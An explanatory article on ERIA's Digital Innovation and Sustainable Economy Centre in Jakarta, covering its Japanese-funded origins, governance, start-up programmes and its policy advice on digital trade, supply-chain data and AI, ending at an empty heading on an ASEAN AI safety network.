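# ERIA's Digital Innovation and Sustainable Economy Centre (E-DISC)

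## What is E-DISC, and who created, funds and runs it?

The ERIA Digital Innovation and Sustainable Economy Centre (E-DISC) is a policy research and start-up centre in Jakarta. It is part of the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA), an international organisation with sixteen member countries. Japan announced funding for the centre in 2022, and ERIA opened it on 24 August 2023. Its staff write policy papers on digital trade for Southeast Asian officials, hold workshops with universities, and organise events and awards for start-ups.

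Most public information about E-DISC comes from ERIA's own press releases and annual reports. Summit statements and a few newspaper items add a little, though the newspaper items mostly follow ERIA's announcements.

### ERIA's place beside ASEAN

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is the regional organisation of Southeast Asia's governments, with eleven member states since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. ERIA's sixteen countries are the ten earlier ASEAN members (Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam) plus Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. All sixteen attend the East Asia Summit, the yearly meeting of the leaders of ASEAN and its main partner countries. The summit's leaders set up ERIA, but sources differ on the year. Japan Energy Event's *H.E. Tetsuya Watanabe*, a speaker biography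 of ERIA's president, gives 2008, while eTrade for all's *ERIA*, a profile on the website of an e-commerce partnership, gives 2007.

ERIA works for ASEAN but is not one of its organs, so the phrase "Asean's research think-tank" in Nation Thailand's *ERIA launches digital innovation centre* (2023) is an understandable mistake. The two bodies were still consulting on a draft memorandum of understanding in June 2026, when ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, asked ERIA's board to help advance it. In *Welcoming Remarks by the Secretary-General of ASEAN* (2026), Kao described ERIA's job as giving decision-makers the intellectual tools to act.

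ERIA's three standing aims are to deepen economic integration, narrow the development gaps between countries, and achieve sustainable development. It can only advise. In 2024, for example, it supplied experts to help draft ASEAN guidelines on reducing crop burning, but ASEAN's agriculture ministers had to endorse them. Those guidelines were a Priority Economic Deliverable, an economic result that the ASEAN chair (the member state that leads ASEAN for a year) promises to produce during its term. Much of ERIA's work for ASEAN consists of helping to research or draft documents that a chair has promised.

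ASEAN member states have been negotiating the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), with policy briefs from E-DISC available to them. The agreement is meant to set regional rules for digital trade and make the countries' digital systems work together. The ASEAN Committee on Science, Technology and Innovation (COSTI) is made up of officials from those states. Koji Hachiyama, then ERIA's chief operating officer, presented the new centre to the committee at the meeting covered in eTrade for all's *ERIA Joins 84th Meeting of ASEAN COSTI*.

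ERIA (2025) describes its Governing Board as its highest decision-making body. The board has seventeen members, made up of one representative from each member country and the Secretary-General of ASEAN. It elects the president, oversees the management and approves the accounts and the budget.

### From concept to launch, 2022–2023

Dates for the centre's creation vary, mainly because heads of government welcomed its "establishment" nine months before it opened.

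The earliest public record of the centre seems to be of a courtesy visit that Satvinder Singh, a Deputy Secretary-General of ASEAN, made to Hachiyama on 2 September 2022. Hachiyama argued that ASEAN needed a single digital market so that it could use common data and run fully digitalised supply chains. He said a new centre would bring academics, officials and companies together to produce practical recommendations. According to ERIA's *Courtesy Visit by Deputy Secretary General of ASEAN Secretariat* (2022), Singh encouraged the plan and both sides expected a pilot soon.

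Over the following weeks, diplomatic statements began to mention the project, as extracts in ERIA's *Annual Report 2022* show. When ASEAN's economic ministers met their counterpart from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) on 17 September, they acknowledged Japan's contribution to ERIA in a sentence that did not mention a centre. On 12 November, the leaders at the ASEAN–Japan Summit in Phnom Penh used nearly the same sentence but added a clause on Japan's cooperation towards establishing a "Centre for Digital Innovation and Sustainable Economy in ERIA". The next day, the East Asia Summit, which includes China and India as well as Japan and the ASEAN countries, welcomed the centre's establishment.

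On 2 December 2022, at an extraordinary meeting of ERIA's Governing Board, Japan's trade minister, Nishimura Yasutoshi, announced a budget of JPY 5 billion for the project, roughly US$37 million at the time. His special adviser, Tetsuya Watanabe, read the speech in his absence. The board elected Watanabe president of ERIA six months later. In its account of the meeting, ERIA (2022) mentions no vote on the centre but reports general support from board members for its future research.

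Consultations with member governments followed. Hachiyama led a delegation to Manila in January 2023, where he discussed the centre with Allan Gepty, an assistant secretary at the Philippine trade department, and visited QBO, a platform that supports Filipino start-ups. According to ERIA (2023), Gepty called the plan timely. The centre was launched in Jakarta on 24 August 2023. Indonesia held the ASEAN chair that year, and its Coordinating Ministry for Economic Affairs co-hosted the event, where the coordinating minister, Airlangga Hartarto, gave the keynote. ERIA called the centre DISC at the time and added the "E" before the end of the year. ERIA's *Annual Report 2023* gives the opening date as 24 August 2024, but this is probably a misprint, because the report covers a period that ended five months before that date.

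### The mandate

ERIA (2023) gave the centre three priorities in its launch announcement, and E-DISC's web page still lists them. The first is digital trade, where the centre is to use technology to support digital goods and services, e-commerce and global value chains (production that runs through several countries). The second is data governance, which means "developing unified rules and cybersecurity measures". The third is innovation and entrepreneurship, which covers help for small businesses and start-ups.

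Alongside these priorities ERIA set four goals, which describe how the centre should work:

1. To foster dialogue between governments and companies, with a view to common data platforms and legal systems that allow data to flow freely and securely across the region.
2. To act as a hub for open innovation, where entrepreneurs, investors, academics and policymakers meet in person and online.
3. To train young people who understand both technology and business, together with universities, research institutes and firms.
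4. To produce practical policy proposals that draw on the private sector's point of view.

This is a broad brief for a small unit, and parts of it lie outside ERIA's power. E-DISC can argue for unified data rules, but only governments can adopt them. It is also a little odd that none of the three priorities is about sustainability, which is in the centre's name and runs through its goals. Artificial intelligence is not a priority either, although one ERIA economist brought up ChatGPT at the launch. ERIA has since made the use of AI one of six priorities for the whole institute in its programme for the fiscal year (ERIA, 2026).

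The fourth goal ties E-DISC's advice to business from the start, because it commits the centre to proposals grounded in the private sector's view. A think tank with that goal will hear more from firms than from consumer groups or trade unions unless it seeks those groups out. ERIA listed neither among the people the centre should bring together.

### Who runs it

E-DISC was planned under ERIA's first president, Hidetoshi Nishimura, and launched under his successor, Watanabe. Nishimura had led ERIA since it began in 2008, and the board unanimously re-elected him to a third term in 2018 (ERIA, 2018). Watanabe took over after his election on 7 June 2023, and his term runs to 2028.

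Hachiyama did most of the visible work of setting up the centre. He began his career in 1992 at the ministry that later became METI, and became chief operating officer in July 2019. According to ERIA (2019), he had run the New York office of Japan's Information Technology Promotion Agency and then worked on national information technology strategy in the Cabinet Secretariat, so he had worked in digital policy well before E-DISC. He was still chief operating officer in June 2024, but Toru Furuichi had succeeded him by June 2025.

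It is unclear who heads E-DISC today. The staff list in ERIA's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) has directors for the Asia Zero Emission Center and the marine plastics centre, but nobody titled director or head of E-DISC. Two people had the centre's subject in their titles: Daisuke Nakayama, Chief Manager for Digital Innovation and Sustainable Economy, and Mahirah Mahusin, Manager for the same. Aladdin Rillo, Managing Director for Policy Design and Operations, ranked above them. At the June 2025 board meeting, the directors for energy, environment and healthcare spoke about their fields, while Rillo spoke for the department that contains E-DISC.

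In the 2026 programme, Chieko Tanabe leads E-DISC Innovate Bridge, the only listed project with the centre's name in its title. Mahusin leads a study of Brunei's readiness for DEFA, and Rillo shares a project on AI in health with Lurong Chen, an economist from ERIA's economic unit. Nakayama leads none of the listed projects, and it is unclear whether he has left. Rillo appears to be the most senior official responsible for the centre, but it is unclear who runs it day to day.

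E-DISC's position within ERIA has also changed. In the year to March 2024, ERIA described it as its youngest unit and gave it its own chapter in the annual report, alongside healthcare, environment and agriculture. A year later, it was part of "knowledge support", one of four sub-departments under Rillo. The change may have been only administrative, since ERIA reorganised more than once in those years, but the other three units kept their chapters.

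The arrangement makes it difficult to tell E-DISC's work from ERIA's, and an ERIA paper on digital policy may not come from E-DISC. According to one paragraph of the 2024 report, E-DISC provides policy briefs for the DEFA negotiations, ERIA submits them to the ASEAN Secretariat, and the public receives them as ERIA policy briefs. Three of the ERIA researchers who spoke for the centre in the launch announcement, including Chen, are listed under the economic or energy unit on the later staff list.

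### The money

The JPY 5 billion pledged in December 2022 is still the only sum publicly linked to the centre. ERIA did not say at the time how many years the money was meant to cover, or how it would be divided between research, staff, premises and events. The board unanimously approved ERIA's accounts and budgets in June 2024 and June 2025, but the institute's notices of those meetings contain no amounts. ERIA appears to have published no budget, spending or headcount figures for E-DISC since the pledge, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money is left.

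This matters for the centre's future because ERIA's overall finances do not look entirely settled. At the meeting where Japan made its pledge, board members recommended bringing in the private sector to help with ERIA's "future financial sustainability". In June 2026 Kao found it encouraging that ASEAN's member states had recognised the need to keep the institute adequately resourced, which suggests that its funding is still an open question.

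Other governments also fund parts of ERIA. In August 2022, the Australian and ASEAN foreign ministers noted AUD 5 million in Australian support for ERIA, about a tenth of what Japan announced for E-DISC alone four months later. In September 2024, Australia resumed funding ERIA's training of officials in Cambodia, Laos and Timor-Leste. There is no sign that any of the Australian money went to E-DISC.

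### Japanese money and ERIA's independence

METI's ties to E-DISC and ERIA could raise concern. METI's minister pledged the money, and the adviser who delivered the pledge, a former METI Director-General for Trade Policy, now heads ERIA, which received it. The chief operating officer who designed the centre also came from METI. The ministry chooses Japan's member of ERIA's Governing Board as well. ERIA (2025) announced in August 2025 that METI had appointed Masakazu Tokura, a former chairman of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. He replaced another former Keidanren chairman, who was also an adviser to METI.

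These secondments and second careers make it likely that the people who choose E-DISC's research topics share METI's view of what is worth studying. Such moves are common in international organisations with one large donor. They were not hidden, and there is no evidence that METI has dictated a finding.

Japan, however, has only one of the board's seventeen seats. In June 2025, China's member came from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the members for Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia and Myanmar were serving government officials. The last two chairs have both been Filipinos, Cielito Habito and, since February 2024, the former trade secretary Ramon Lopez. A centre that openly served Japan against its neighbours would need these members' approval every year. The same board, rather than METI, elected Watanabe.

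The board may not watch E-DISC closely, since it holds one regular meeting a year, with an occasional extra one, and oversees all of ERIA's work, from oil stocks to ageing. Thirteen members attended the December 2022 meeting, some of them online, and the June 2025 member list had no names for the seats of India and Thailand. The board can block a bad president or a bad budget, but it is much less likely to notice that one donor's interests have shaped the choice of research topics, which is where Japanese influence on E-DISC is easiest to see.

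The car industry is the clearest example. In a December 2022 speech, the METI minister said he hoped to work with ERIA on more sophisticated supply chains. By early 2025, E-DISC was studying the digital skills that ASEAN's car industry needs, and ERIA was running the fifth phase of a project on digital supply chains, which also concentrated on cars, in six ASEAN countries and Japan. Japanese manufacturers have a great deal at stake in this subject, but so do Thailand and Indonesia, where many of the factories are. The policy papers on DEFA are a counterexample, since E-DISC prepared them for a negotiation in which Japan did not take part.

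The centre's commitment to the free flow of data is more ambiguous. Japan has pressed for this internationally for years, so a critic might see the goal as the donor's policy presented as a regional one. Yet the East Asia Summit leaders, including China's, acknowledged the importance of "data free flow with trust" in the same November 2022 statement that welcomed the centre. Governments can accept that phrase and still disagree about how much trust they require before data may flow. To show that E-DISC favours Japan, a critic would need evidence that its papers take Japan's side on that narrower question. No outside evaluation of the centre seems to have examined this.

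## What does E-DISC do for start-ups, and with whom?

E-DISC researches the problems start-ups face and advises governments on them. It also introduces selected companies to investors, large firms and officials. It does not appear to invest in start-ups, and the only money it is known to have offered them is a US$10,000 research grant for the winners of its award.

### The first policy roundtable

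E-DISC began its start-up work with a one-day roundtable at its Jakarta office on 29 January 2024. *First ASEAN Startup Policy Roundtable* (Mahusin, Prilliadi and Muhammad, 2024) lists eleven speakers. Two came from the Asian Development Bank, and one each from the UN's industrial development agency, Huawei Cloud, Amazon Web Services, two Thai funding agencies, a Singapore university, an impact investor (one that seeks social as well as financial returns) and two organisations that support start-ups. The ASEAN Secretariat and COSTI also took part. E-DISC later held a second roundtable, on AI start-ups.

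Participants discussing infrastructure heard how the South Korean government had led efforts to build digital networks for thirty years. They proposed technology transfer between countries, joint forums on cloud computing, and regional sites near universities that were ready for them. The main example of a public–private partnership was Huawei's own start-up programme in Singapore, which draws about 1,800 applications a year. Huawei and Amazon sell cloud services to start-ups, so they had a commercial interest in this part of the discussion.

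According to Mahusin and colleagues, investment in Southeast Asian tech start-ups fell by 65% in 2023, from US$12.4 billion to US$4.3 billion, compared with a 38% fall worldwide. At the finance session that followed, speakers recommended looking beyond venture capital (funds that buy stakes in young companies) to family money, government grants and impact funds. Some participants doubted that money was the main constraint. They saw a surplus of funds and a shortage of promising companies, and wanted a platform to help investors find good deals.

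The director of QBO, the Philippine start-up platform, described a brain drain that leaves young firms competing with established ones for a small pool of staff. Suggested remedies included apprenticeships, better pay and shares in the company. Others questioned offering shares, since they are worth little to employees when few start-ups are sold or listed.

Regulation got the least attention. Mahusin and her colleagues call the lack of a cohesive regulatory framework a significant obstacle, but the agenda had no session on it. Singapore's low capital gains taxes and supportive laws came up in scattered remarks, and Hachiyama mentioned DEFA and ASEAN's voluntary guide on AI governance in his opening speech.

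### The 2024 White Paper

E-DISC's largest publication on start-ups is *Towards an ASEAN Innovation Ecosystem* (2024), also known as the One ASEAN Start-up White Paper, which carries the centre's name on its cover. ERIA launched it in Vientiane on 9 October 2024, during the ASEAN Business and Investment Summit. ERIA (2024) named Giulia Ajmone Marsan, the head of E-DISC's start-up and inclusion programmes, as its main author. The consultancy Deloitte collected data, conducted and summarised the interviews, and drafted notes on ASEAN's ten members at the time.

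Deloitte interviewed people at 54 organisations: 24 start-ups, 14 venture capital firms, 10 government agencies and 6 incubators and similar bodies. ERIA calls this a survey. A sample of 54 can hardly be representative, although ERIA says it chose respondents from every country and various industries to make it so. Ten of the organisations were in Singapore and only three in Myanmar. Some also had other links to E-DISC. Two of the start-ups, FathomX and SalaTech, won rounds of its award in the same year.

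A bigger weakness is that the authors do not say how many interviewees raised each problem, so readers cannot tell whether a complaint is common or isolated. For instance, the claim that Indonesian capital gains taxes of 30–35% drive foreign investors away rests on an interview with one Indonesian venture capital firm, which would presumably benefit from lower taxes. The interviews are more useful as a source of examples, such as the telecoms company in Brunei that said it recruited engineers from Eastern Europe because it could not find them at home.

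The authors identified three main problems from the interviews: access to capital, markets and talent. Most of their figures on these problems come from other organisations.

On capital, they repeat the roundtable report's figure of a 65% fall in investment, for which that report gives no source. They say capital is scarcest for companies that have not yet raised a first round of venture capital, and in small markets such as Cambodia and Laos. One Singapore investor told them money for later rounds was plentiful, which may explain why investors at the roundtable saw a surplus while founders saw a shortage.

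Starting a business took 33 days and 13 procedures in the Philippines, compared with 1.5 days and two procedures in Singapore, according to World Bank data from 2020. In an HSBC survey of more than 3,500 businesses, 29% named the pace of regulatory change as a hurdle in ASEAN, but 91% planned to expand there anyway. Start-ups that can't afford lawyers may be more easily deterred.

To assess talent, the authors use the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds. Singapore was the only ASEAN participant to beat the OECD average in 2022, scoring 575 in mathematics against an average of 472, while Indonesia scored 366. The authors also cite a projected shortfall of about 600,000 digital professionals in Indonesia by 2030. ERIA repeated this figure, which dates back to 2021, in its launch announcement.

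The authors made some calculations of their own, including one on unicorns (privately held start-ups worth at least US$1 billion). Using counts from the data firm CB Insights, they found 31 in ASEAN in July 2024, or 0.45 for every 10 million people. This is close to the rates in India (0.50) and Japan (0.56), but far below that of the United States (19.59). They conclude that ASEAN's potential for start-up growth is comparable to that of some neighbours, despite its weak universities and low research spending.

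That conclusion depends heavily on Singapore, which had 17 of the 31 unicorns. The other nine countries had 14 among roughly 680 million people, or about 0.2 per 10 million, barely more than South Africa's 0.17. The regional average is therefore a poor guide to a founder's chances in Manila or Phnom Penh.

The White Paper ends with ten recommendations. Several are general appeals: to make innovation an urgent priority, to fit policy to each country, to support every part of the start-up system, to recognise what start-ups contribute to the UN's development goals, and to take a larger role in the world. The more practical ones are:

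- Help early-stage funding reach smaller countries and places outside the capitals.
- Write DEFA with start-ups in mind, and consider visas for skilled workers and entrepreneurs that cover the whole region.
- Strengthen schools, universities and research organisations.
- Collect better innovation statistics. Cambodia's latest figure for research spending dated from 2015, and Laos had no usable one.
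- Improve coordination between COSTI, the ASEAN committee on small businesses and other bodies whose work overlaps.

The ten recommendations are sensible, but the authors give no costs or deadlines and do not rank them. A minister who accepted them all would still have to decide whether to fund schools or a seed fund first. On statistics, the authors recommend partnerships with research bodies "including E-DISC", so the centre is partly recommending itself.

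### Innovate Bridge, from application to follow-up

E-DISC Innovate Bridge takes start-ups from ASEAN countries and India to Japan for about a week. It has run twice, in May 2025 and from 26 April to 1 May 2026. Both trips centred on SusHi Tech Tokyo, one of Asia's largest start-up events. The Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO), Japan's trade promotion agency, worked with E-DISC on both.

Companies apply online. For the second round, E-DISC explained the programme in a video call on 12 January 2026 (ERIA, *E-DISC Innovate Bridge 2026*), and the application deadline was 20 January (ERIA, *E-DISC Innovate Bridge Cohort 2*). In 2025, E-DISC chose 12 start-ups from eight ASEAN countries and India out of more than 100 applicants (ERIA, 2025). It chose 12 again in 2026, but ERIA's summary of that round does not give the number of applicants.

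In Japan, the start-ups exhibit at the conference. In 2025 they shared an ERIA Pavilion for three days, and several Southeast Asian ambassadors visited them there. They also toured JETRO's headquarters and innovation sites belonging to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Mitsui and the railway company JR East. The 2026 group visited a University of Tokyo laboratory and start-up hubs in Osaka.

Founders then pitch their businesses to possible partners. E-DISC hosts a pitching event, the Japan–ASEAN/India Open Innovation Exchange, which drew over 150 participants in 2025. In 2026 the founders pitched at the conference and at exchanges in Osaka and Tokyo. The Tokyo exchange had about 80 places. The invitation, ERIA's *Japan-ASEAN/Indian Open Innovation Exchange*, is in Japanese and promotes the evening as a chance for Japanese companies to explore innovation partnerships in the region. Innovate Bridge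 therefore also helps Japanese businesses scout for partners, which fits with Japan's funding of the centre.

The one-to-one business matching is the part most likely to produce a deal. In the notice for the first round, ERIA's *E-DISC Innovate Bridge*, the organisers promised "targeted, high-impact meetings" with key stakeholders. Follow-up in 2025 included a further programme with JETRO in Kyoto on 13 May. For 2026, ERIA lists follow-up to the meetings and site visits but does not describe it. ERIA also planned surveys to learn how cross-border partnerships work in practice.

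ERIA reports no contracts, investments or survey results in its accounts of the two rounds. It advertised the second round as building on the "success" of the first, but its account of the first gives figures only for applicants, start-ups and guests. Some deals may have gone unannounced, since private companies often keep them quiet. But ERIA wrote its summary of the second round more than a year after the first trip, when it could probably have said how many of the first 12 companies had found a Japanese customer, partner or investor. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the programme leads to business or mainly to new contacts.

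Even a list of deals would not show whether the start-ups needed E-DISC to get them. Other organisations offer similar trips. According to the ASEAN Centre for Energy's *Top 8 Startups of ASEAN SPARKS Elevate Spotlight Cleantech Innovation* (2026), a separate programme took eight clean-technology start-ups to SusHi Tech Tokyo in 2026. The programme held a pitching and matchmaking event at Tokyo Innovation Base on 30 April, the day before E-DISC's exchange in the same building. A fair test would compare the 12 chosen companies with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and ERIA should have the records to make this comparison.

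### The award and the health events

The One ASEAN Startup Award ran through 2024. It had one category for digital and AI companies and another for "impact" start-ups, which aim at social or environmental benefits as well as profit. Anyone could nominate a company that operated in an ASEAN country, wherever it came from. Thirty finalists, four of them headquartered in Japan, pitched in preliminary rounds in Manila, Kuala Lumpur and Phnom Penh, with ten in each city. The winners went on to a final in Vientiane on 9 October.

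The prize focuses more on research than on investment. Winners receive a US$10,000 grant, access to E-DISC's contacts and an invitation to work with ERIA on a year-long research project. Nominees had to propose a research topic to enter.

ERIA's records of the final contradict each other. ERIA (2024) announced Toybox Creations and Technology, from Malaysia, as the digital winner and FINA Fintech, from Laos, as the impact winner. But ERIA states in the White Paper that the Lao chamber of commerce had invited FINA to pitch and that FINA was not competing. Perhaps the organisers changed the rules late, or the White Paper is wrong. If the White Paper is right, the three impact start-ups that had won their places in earlier rounds lost to a company that had not gone through those rounds.

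Toybox is the clearest example of the award leading to something lasting. It makes TOY8, a digital tool that screens preschool children for developmental delays. ERIA's 2026 programme includes a study, with Toybox as a partner, of whether Indonesia could use the tool. ERIA's health researchers lead the study, so it is not strictly E-DISC's work. They hope to produce cost-effectiveness evidence that would support a national budget for such screening.

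For a small company this could be worth far more than the grant, so independence matters. Toybox is helping to study the market for its own product. Its co-founder, Masaki Ishibashi, also appears to be the Ishibashi who co-wrote the 2025 ERIA report whose recommendations the study follows up. The earlier evidence ERIA cites is a Malaysian case-control study that found the tool highly accurate. Such studies compare children known to have delays with children known not to have them, and they often make a test look more accurate than it is in ordinary use.

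E-DISC has since done more work on health with ERIA's Health and Social Welfare Unit. In November 2025 they held Health Innovation Spark for Kids (HITS4KIDS), for start-ups working on children's health. They followed it with HITS4WOMEN, on women's health, which included a pitching contest, awards, one-to-one business matching, group discussions and a visit to a women's clinic. ERIA credits the first event with "strong outcomes" but does not specify them in its summary.

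### Agreements with universities and business

ERIA, rather than E-DISC, signs the formal agreements behind this work. On 16 December 2023, ERIA signed memoranda of understanding with Institut Teknologi Bandung in Indonesia and De La Salle University in the Philippines, and a letter of intent with Universiti Teknologi Malaysia. Japan's trade minister witnessed the signing in Tokyo, at an event METI co-hosted.

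According to ERIA (2023), the parties plan to do research and hold events together, exchange information about their countries, recommend policies, and develop new ways to train people for digital work. ERIA called this a first step towards an ASEAN Technology University Network. Ten months later, in the White Paper, it was still "working on establishing" a network of technical universities.

On 25 November 2024, ERIA signed a memorandum with JETRO's Jakarta office and BNI Ventures, the venture capital arm of the Indonesian state bank BNI. The three agreed to share information about the start-ups in BNI Ventures' network, widen that network and cooperate on events (ERIA, 2024). The announcement contains no promise of money for start-ups. The memorandum ran for one year, so it would have lapsed in November 2025 unless all three agreed to renew it.

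## What does E-DISC recommend on digital trade, data and artificial intelligence?

E-DISC's researchers want data to move more easily between ASEAN countries and want AI rules that small companies can afford to follow. They and other ERIA staff set out most of this advice in two February 2024 reports on supply chains, a May 2025 policy brief on AI, and the report of an April 2025 start-up roundtable. Only the roundtable report carries E-DISC's name.

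### Sharing data along supply chains

Manufacturers often know little about the companies that supply their suppliers. If a distant factory closes, they may struggle to find another source. Oikawa and Machida (2024), in *Vision for the Digitalisation of Supply Chains in ASEAN and Japan*, proposed that companies in the region share data to deal with this. Keita Oikawa is an ERIA economist, and he and his co-editor did the work in 2023 to mark fifty years of ASEAN–Japan cooperation. They chose four uses for the data:

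- A map of suppliers, with each company's products, capacity, costs and quality.
- Warnings of risks such as disasters, strikes, plant shutdowns and material shortages.
- Carbon footprints that every company calculates by the same rules.
- Design and research files, so that buyers and suppliers can develop parts together.

The platform would need common data formats, secure software to connect companies' systems, and rules on who may see which data. Workers and managers would also need training. The main model is Catena-X, a data network for the European car industry. Oikawa and Machida want an Asian version that puts more weight on data sovereignty, meaning clear rules on who owns and controls shared data. They note that attitudes to open data in ASEAN may differ from those on other continents, and want data-sharing guidelines that suit the region.

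A second report, co-edited by E-DISC's manager Mahirah Mahusin, covers carbon footprints in the car industry. To calculate a car's full footprint, a manufacturer needs figures from every layer of suppliers, down to small workshops. Oikawa, Machida and Mahusin (2024), in *Use Case Concretisation*, expect many small suppliers to be reluctant to share this data, because they may see little benefit in it and fear leaks. Many also lack the software and staff to calculate emissions for each product. Governments' rules on data and on calculating emissions also differ, which adds to the difficulty.

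Catena-X has not solved this problem. According to Oikawa and colleagues, 28 core members, mostly large companies, dominate its decisions, and small suppliers have little influence. The three editors suggest attracting small suppliers with help on carbon reporting and better data systems, but that may not be enough to attract them. Oikawa and Machida present the supplier map as a way for suppliers to find customers, but a buyer who can compare every supplier's costs and capacity can also bargain harder over prices.

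The second report's contributors came mainly from larger businesses. Five of the eight secretariat members worked for Boston Consulting Group, and the six outside experts included executives from Toyota Tsusho's Thai company and a Denso manufacturer in Thailand. None of the six appears to have come from a small supplier. According to Oikawa and Machida's figures, Japanese brands hold about 90% of Indonesia's car market, so Japanese companies would be among the main users of the data.

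ERIA's *Building a Sustainable Digital Economy* describes a forum where Oikawa also presented the carbon proposal to panellists from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Japan. The first plan was to set up an organisation to promote the idea in the second half of 2024. ERIA was still working on digital supply chains in 2025, but it does not appear to have announced a platform that companies use.

### The 2025 policy brief on AI

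Hilmy Prilliadi, a research associate on E-DISC's team, argues in *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* (2025) that governments should use DEFA, then still under negotiation, to bring their AI policies closer together. ERIA published the short brief under its own name.

The first is weak governance. By his count, only six ASEAN members had a national AI strategy, while the others relied on broader digital policies. He thinks biased algorithms, misuse of data and cyberattacks get too little attention as a result. The regional ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. It sets out principles such as transparency, fairness, security and human oversight, and gives practical advice to organisations that develop or use AI. Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026) notes that ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance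 published an extension on generative AI in 2025.

Countries also differ in how ready they are to use AI. Singapore has strong infrastructure and government support, while poorer members lack skilled workers and reliable networks. Small businesses everywhere struggle with cost, complexity and a lack of expertise.

Data is the third problem. Incompatible national policies make datasets hard to combine, and too few datasets reflect the region's languages and cultures. A health or farming tool trained on foreign data may therefore work badly for local users.

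The last problem Prilliadi raises is energy. Data centres used 7% of Singapore's electricity and may use 12% by 2030. Investors had committed more than US$50 billion to AI-ready data centres in the region, half of it in Malaysia. Kao (2026), in *Opening Remarks*, cited a forecast that demand from ASEAN's data centres would rise from 2.6 gigawatts in 2025 to 10.7 gigawatts in 2035.

To see what DEFA might include, Prilliadi looked at three agreements with clauses on AI: the UK–Australia free trade agreement, the UK–Ukraine digital trade agreement and the Korea–Singapore digital partnership agreement. The clauses encourage cooperation on standards, exchange of information and trustworthy use of AI, but none is binding. For the Korea–Singapore agreement, he cites the two countries' 2006 free trade agreement, which is probably the wrong document.

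Trade rules that do not mention AI also affect it. Prilliadi points to provisions on moving data across borders, storing it locally, protecting personal information and disclosing source code. Commitments to open services markets can also determine whether a foreign company may sell data processing. A country could therefore accept a vague AI clause and still make a firm commitment on the data that AI companies need.

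He ends with five recommendations:

1. Put flexible provisions on AI and other new technologies into DEFA, based on ethical principles and in line with international standards.
2. Work with partner countries to train officials and employees, giving priority to poorer members and groups with less access to training.
3. Help small businesses adopt AI through training, tax benefits, grants and regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test a product under supervision with some rules relaxed.
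4. Support datasets that reflect the region's cultures and languages, following projects in Singapore and Thailand.
5. Offer tax incentives for green data centres and smart electricity grids.

DEFA matters most here because it was the only one of the five with a treaty and a deadline. But the word "flexible" leaves most of the difficult choices open. Prilliadi does not draft a clause, say which uses of AI need stricter treatment, or explain what should happen if a country ignores its commitments. These omissions are understandable in a four-page brief, but a negotiator would need those details.

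### How strong is the brief's evidence?

Prilliadi's main economic claim is that AI will contribute 10%–18% of ASEAN's GDP, or nearly US$1 trillion, by 2030. The figure comes from a 2020 report by the consultancy Kearney and EDBI, a Singapore state investor. It predates ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have checked it against companies' gains since then. It could be too low, since AI has improved greatly, or too high, since businesses can take years to change how they work. Kearney also sells companies advice on adopting technology, which is another reason to want a second estimate.

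Repetition has made the figure look better supported than it is. ERIA's president, Watanabe, told the roundtable in April 2025 that AI could add up to US$1 trillion, and Kao repeated the Kearney range in Beijing in May 2026. Kao added that DEFA could raise AI's contribution to as much as US$2 trillion, but had earlier in the same speech given that sum as DEFA's projected boost to the whole digital economy.

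The brief's only chart compares countries' scores for AI governance and ethics in a 2024 index with the gains that Kearney and EDBI forecast for them. Prilliadi observes that countries with AI strategies have better scores and larger expected gains. The chart can cover at most ten countries, and wealth could explain the whole pattern, because rich countries can afford both capable regulators and advanced technology. The forecasts also date from 2020, so the 2024 governance scores cannot have caused them. Prilliadi concedes that governance is not the only factor, but the chart does not show that it is a factor.

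His count of six strategies dates from May 2025. ASEAN has since gained a member, and governments have had more than eighteen months to publish new plans. A strategy is also a poor measure of governance, because a country can publish one without passing a law or hiring anyone to enforce it.

Different data rules in each country make it more expensive for a start-up to expand, whether AI adds 2% or 18% to GDP, so the argument for cooperation does not depend on a trillion-dollar forecast. The forecast matters when a minister decides how much public money to spend on AI, but it is weak evidence for that decision.

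### The second start-up roundtable

E-DISC held the Second ASEAN Start-up Roundtable in Jakarta on 28–29 April 2025, with COSTI's endorsement. Officials, academics, investors and founders discussed computing, skills, regulation and investment. ERIA's *Beyond the Hype* summarises their views, usually without naming the speaker, so readers often can't tell whether a proposal had wide support.

In the keynote, the Matsuo–Iwasawa Lab, a University of Tokyo AI laboratory that has helped to produce start-ups, advised ASEAN companies to act as "systems integrators" by adapting models developed elsewhere for local farms, factories or public services. Adapting a model for a particular job takes far less electricity and computing power than training a large one from scratch. Local companies also know their customers and languages better than developers in California or Beijing do. During a site visit,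 participants saw Sahabat-AI, a language model that the Indonesian company GoTo and a telecoms partner offer for Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese.

In the session on skills, other participants wanted to go further and asked how ASEAN could move from using AI to building it and doing original research. They said start-ups that build multilingual models often register in the United States because they can raise more money there. Both groups may be right. Most start-ups have no reason to train their own foundation model, but a region where nobody can do so depends on foreign developers to set prices, grant access and fix faults.

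Even adapters need computing power, so participants proposed regional computing centres that start-ups could share. In one version, governments would pay for the first equipment and users' fees would cover the upkeep. Their example was ABCI 3.0, a Japanese public system with 6,128 Nvidia chips that runs within six megawatts and saves power by cooling with hot water. The proposal does not specify which country would host the machines, or who would get priority when demand exceeded supply. Sharing resources has some political support. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that Singapore plans to promote shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders when it chairs ASEAN.

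On regulation, participants thought ASEAN's legal systems were too different for a single set of rules any time soon. They preferred mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's checks instead of repeating them. For example, a medical AI tool approved in Malaysia might not need a full second review in Thailand. This could save start-ups a lot of money, but it works only if regulators trust each other. Otherwise, companies may apply wherever the checks are easiest.

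Participants also wanted governments to buy more from AI start-ups. They pointed to Canada, where the federal government keeps a list of AI suppliers that have passed an initial review. They said many investors have a background in finance and find it difficult to judge an AI product, so they recommended training for investors and more public money for trial projects with large companies.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

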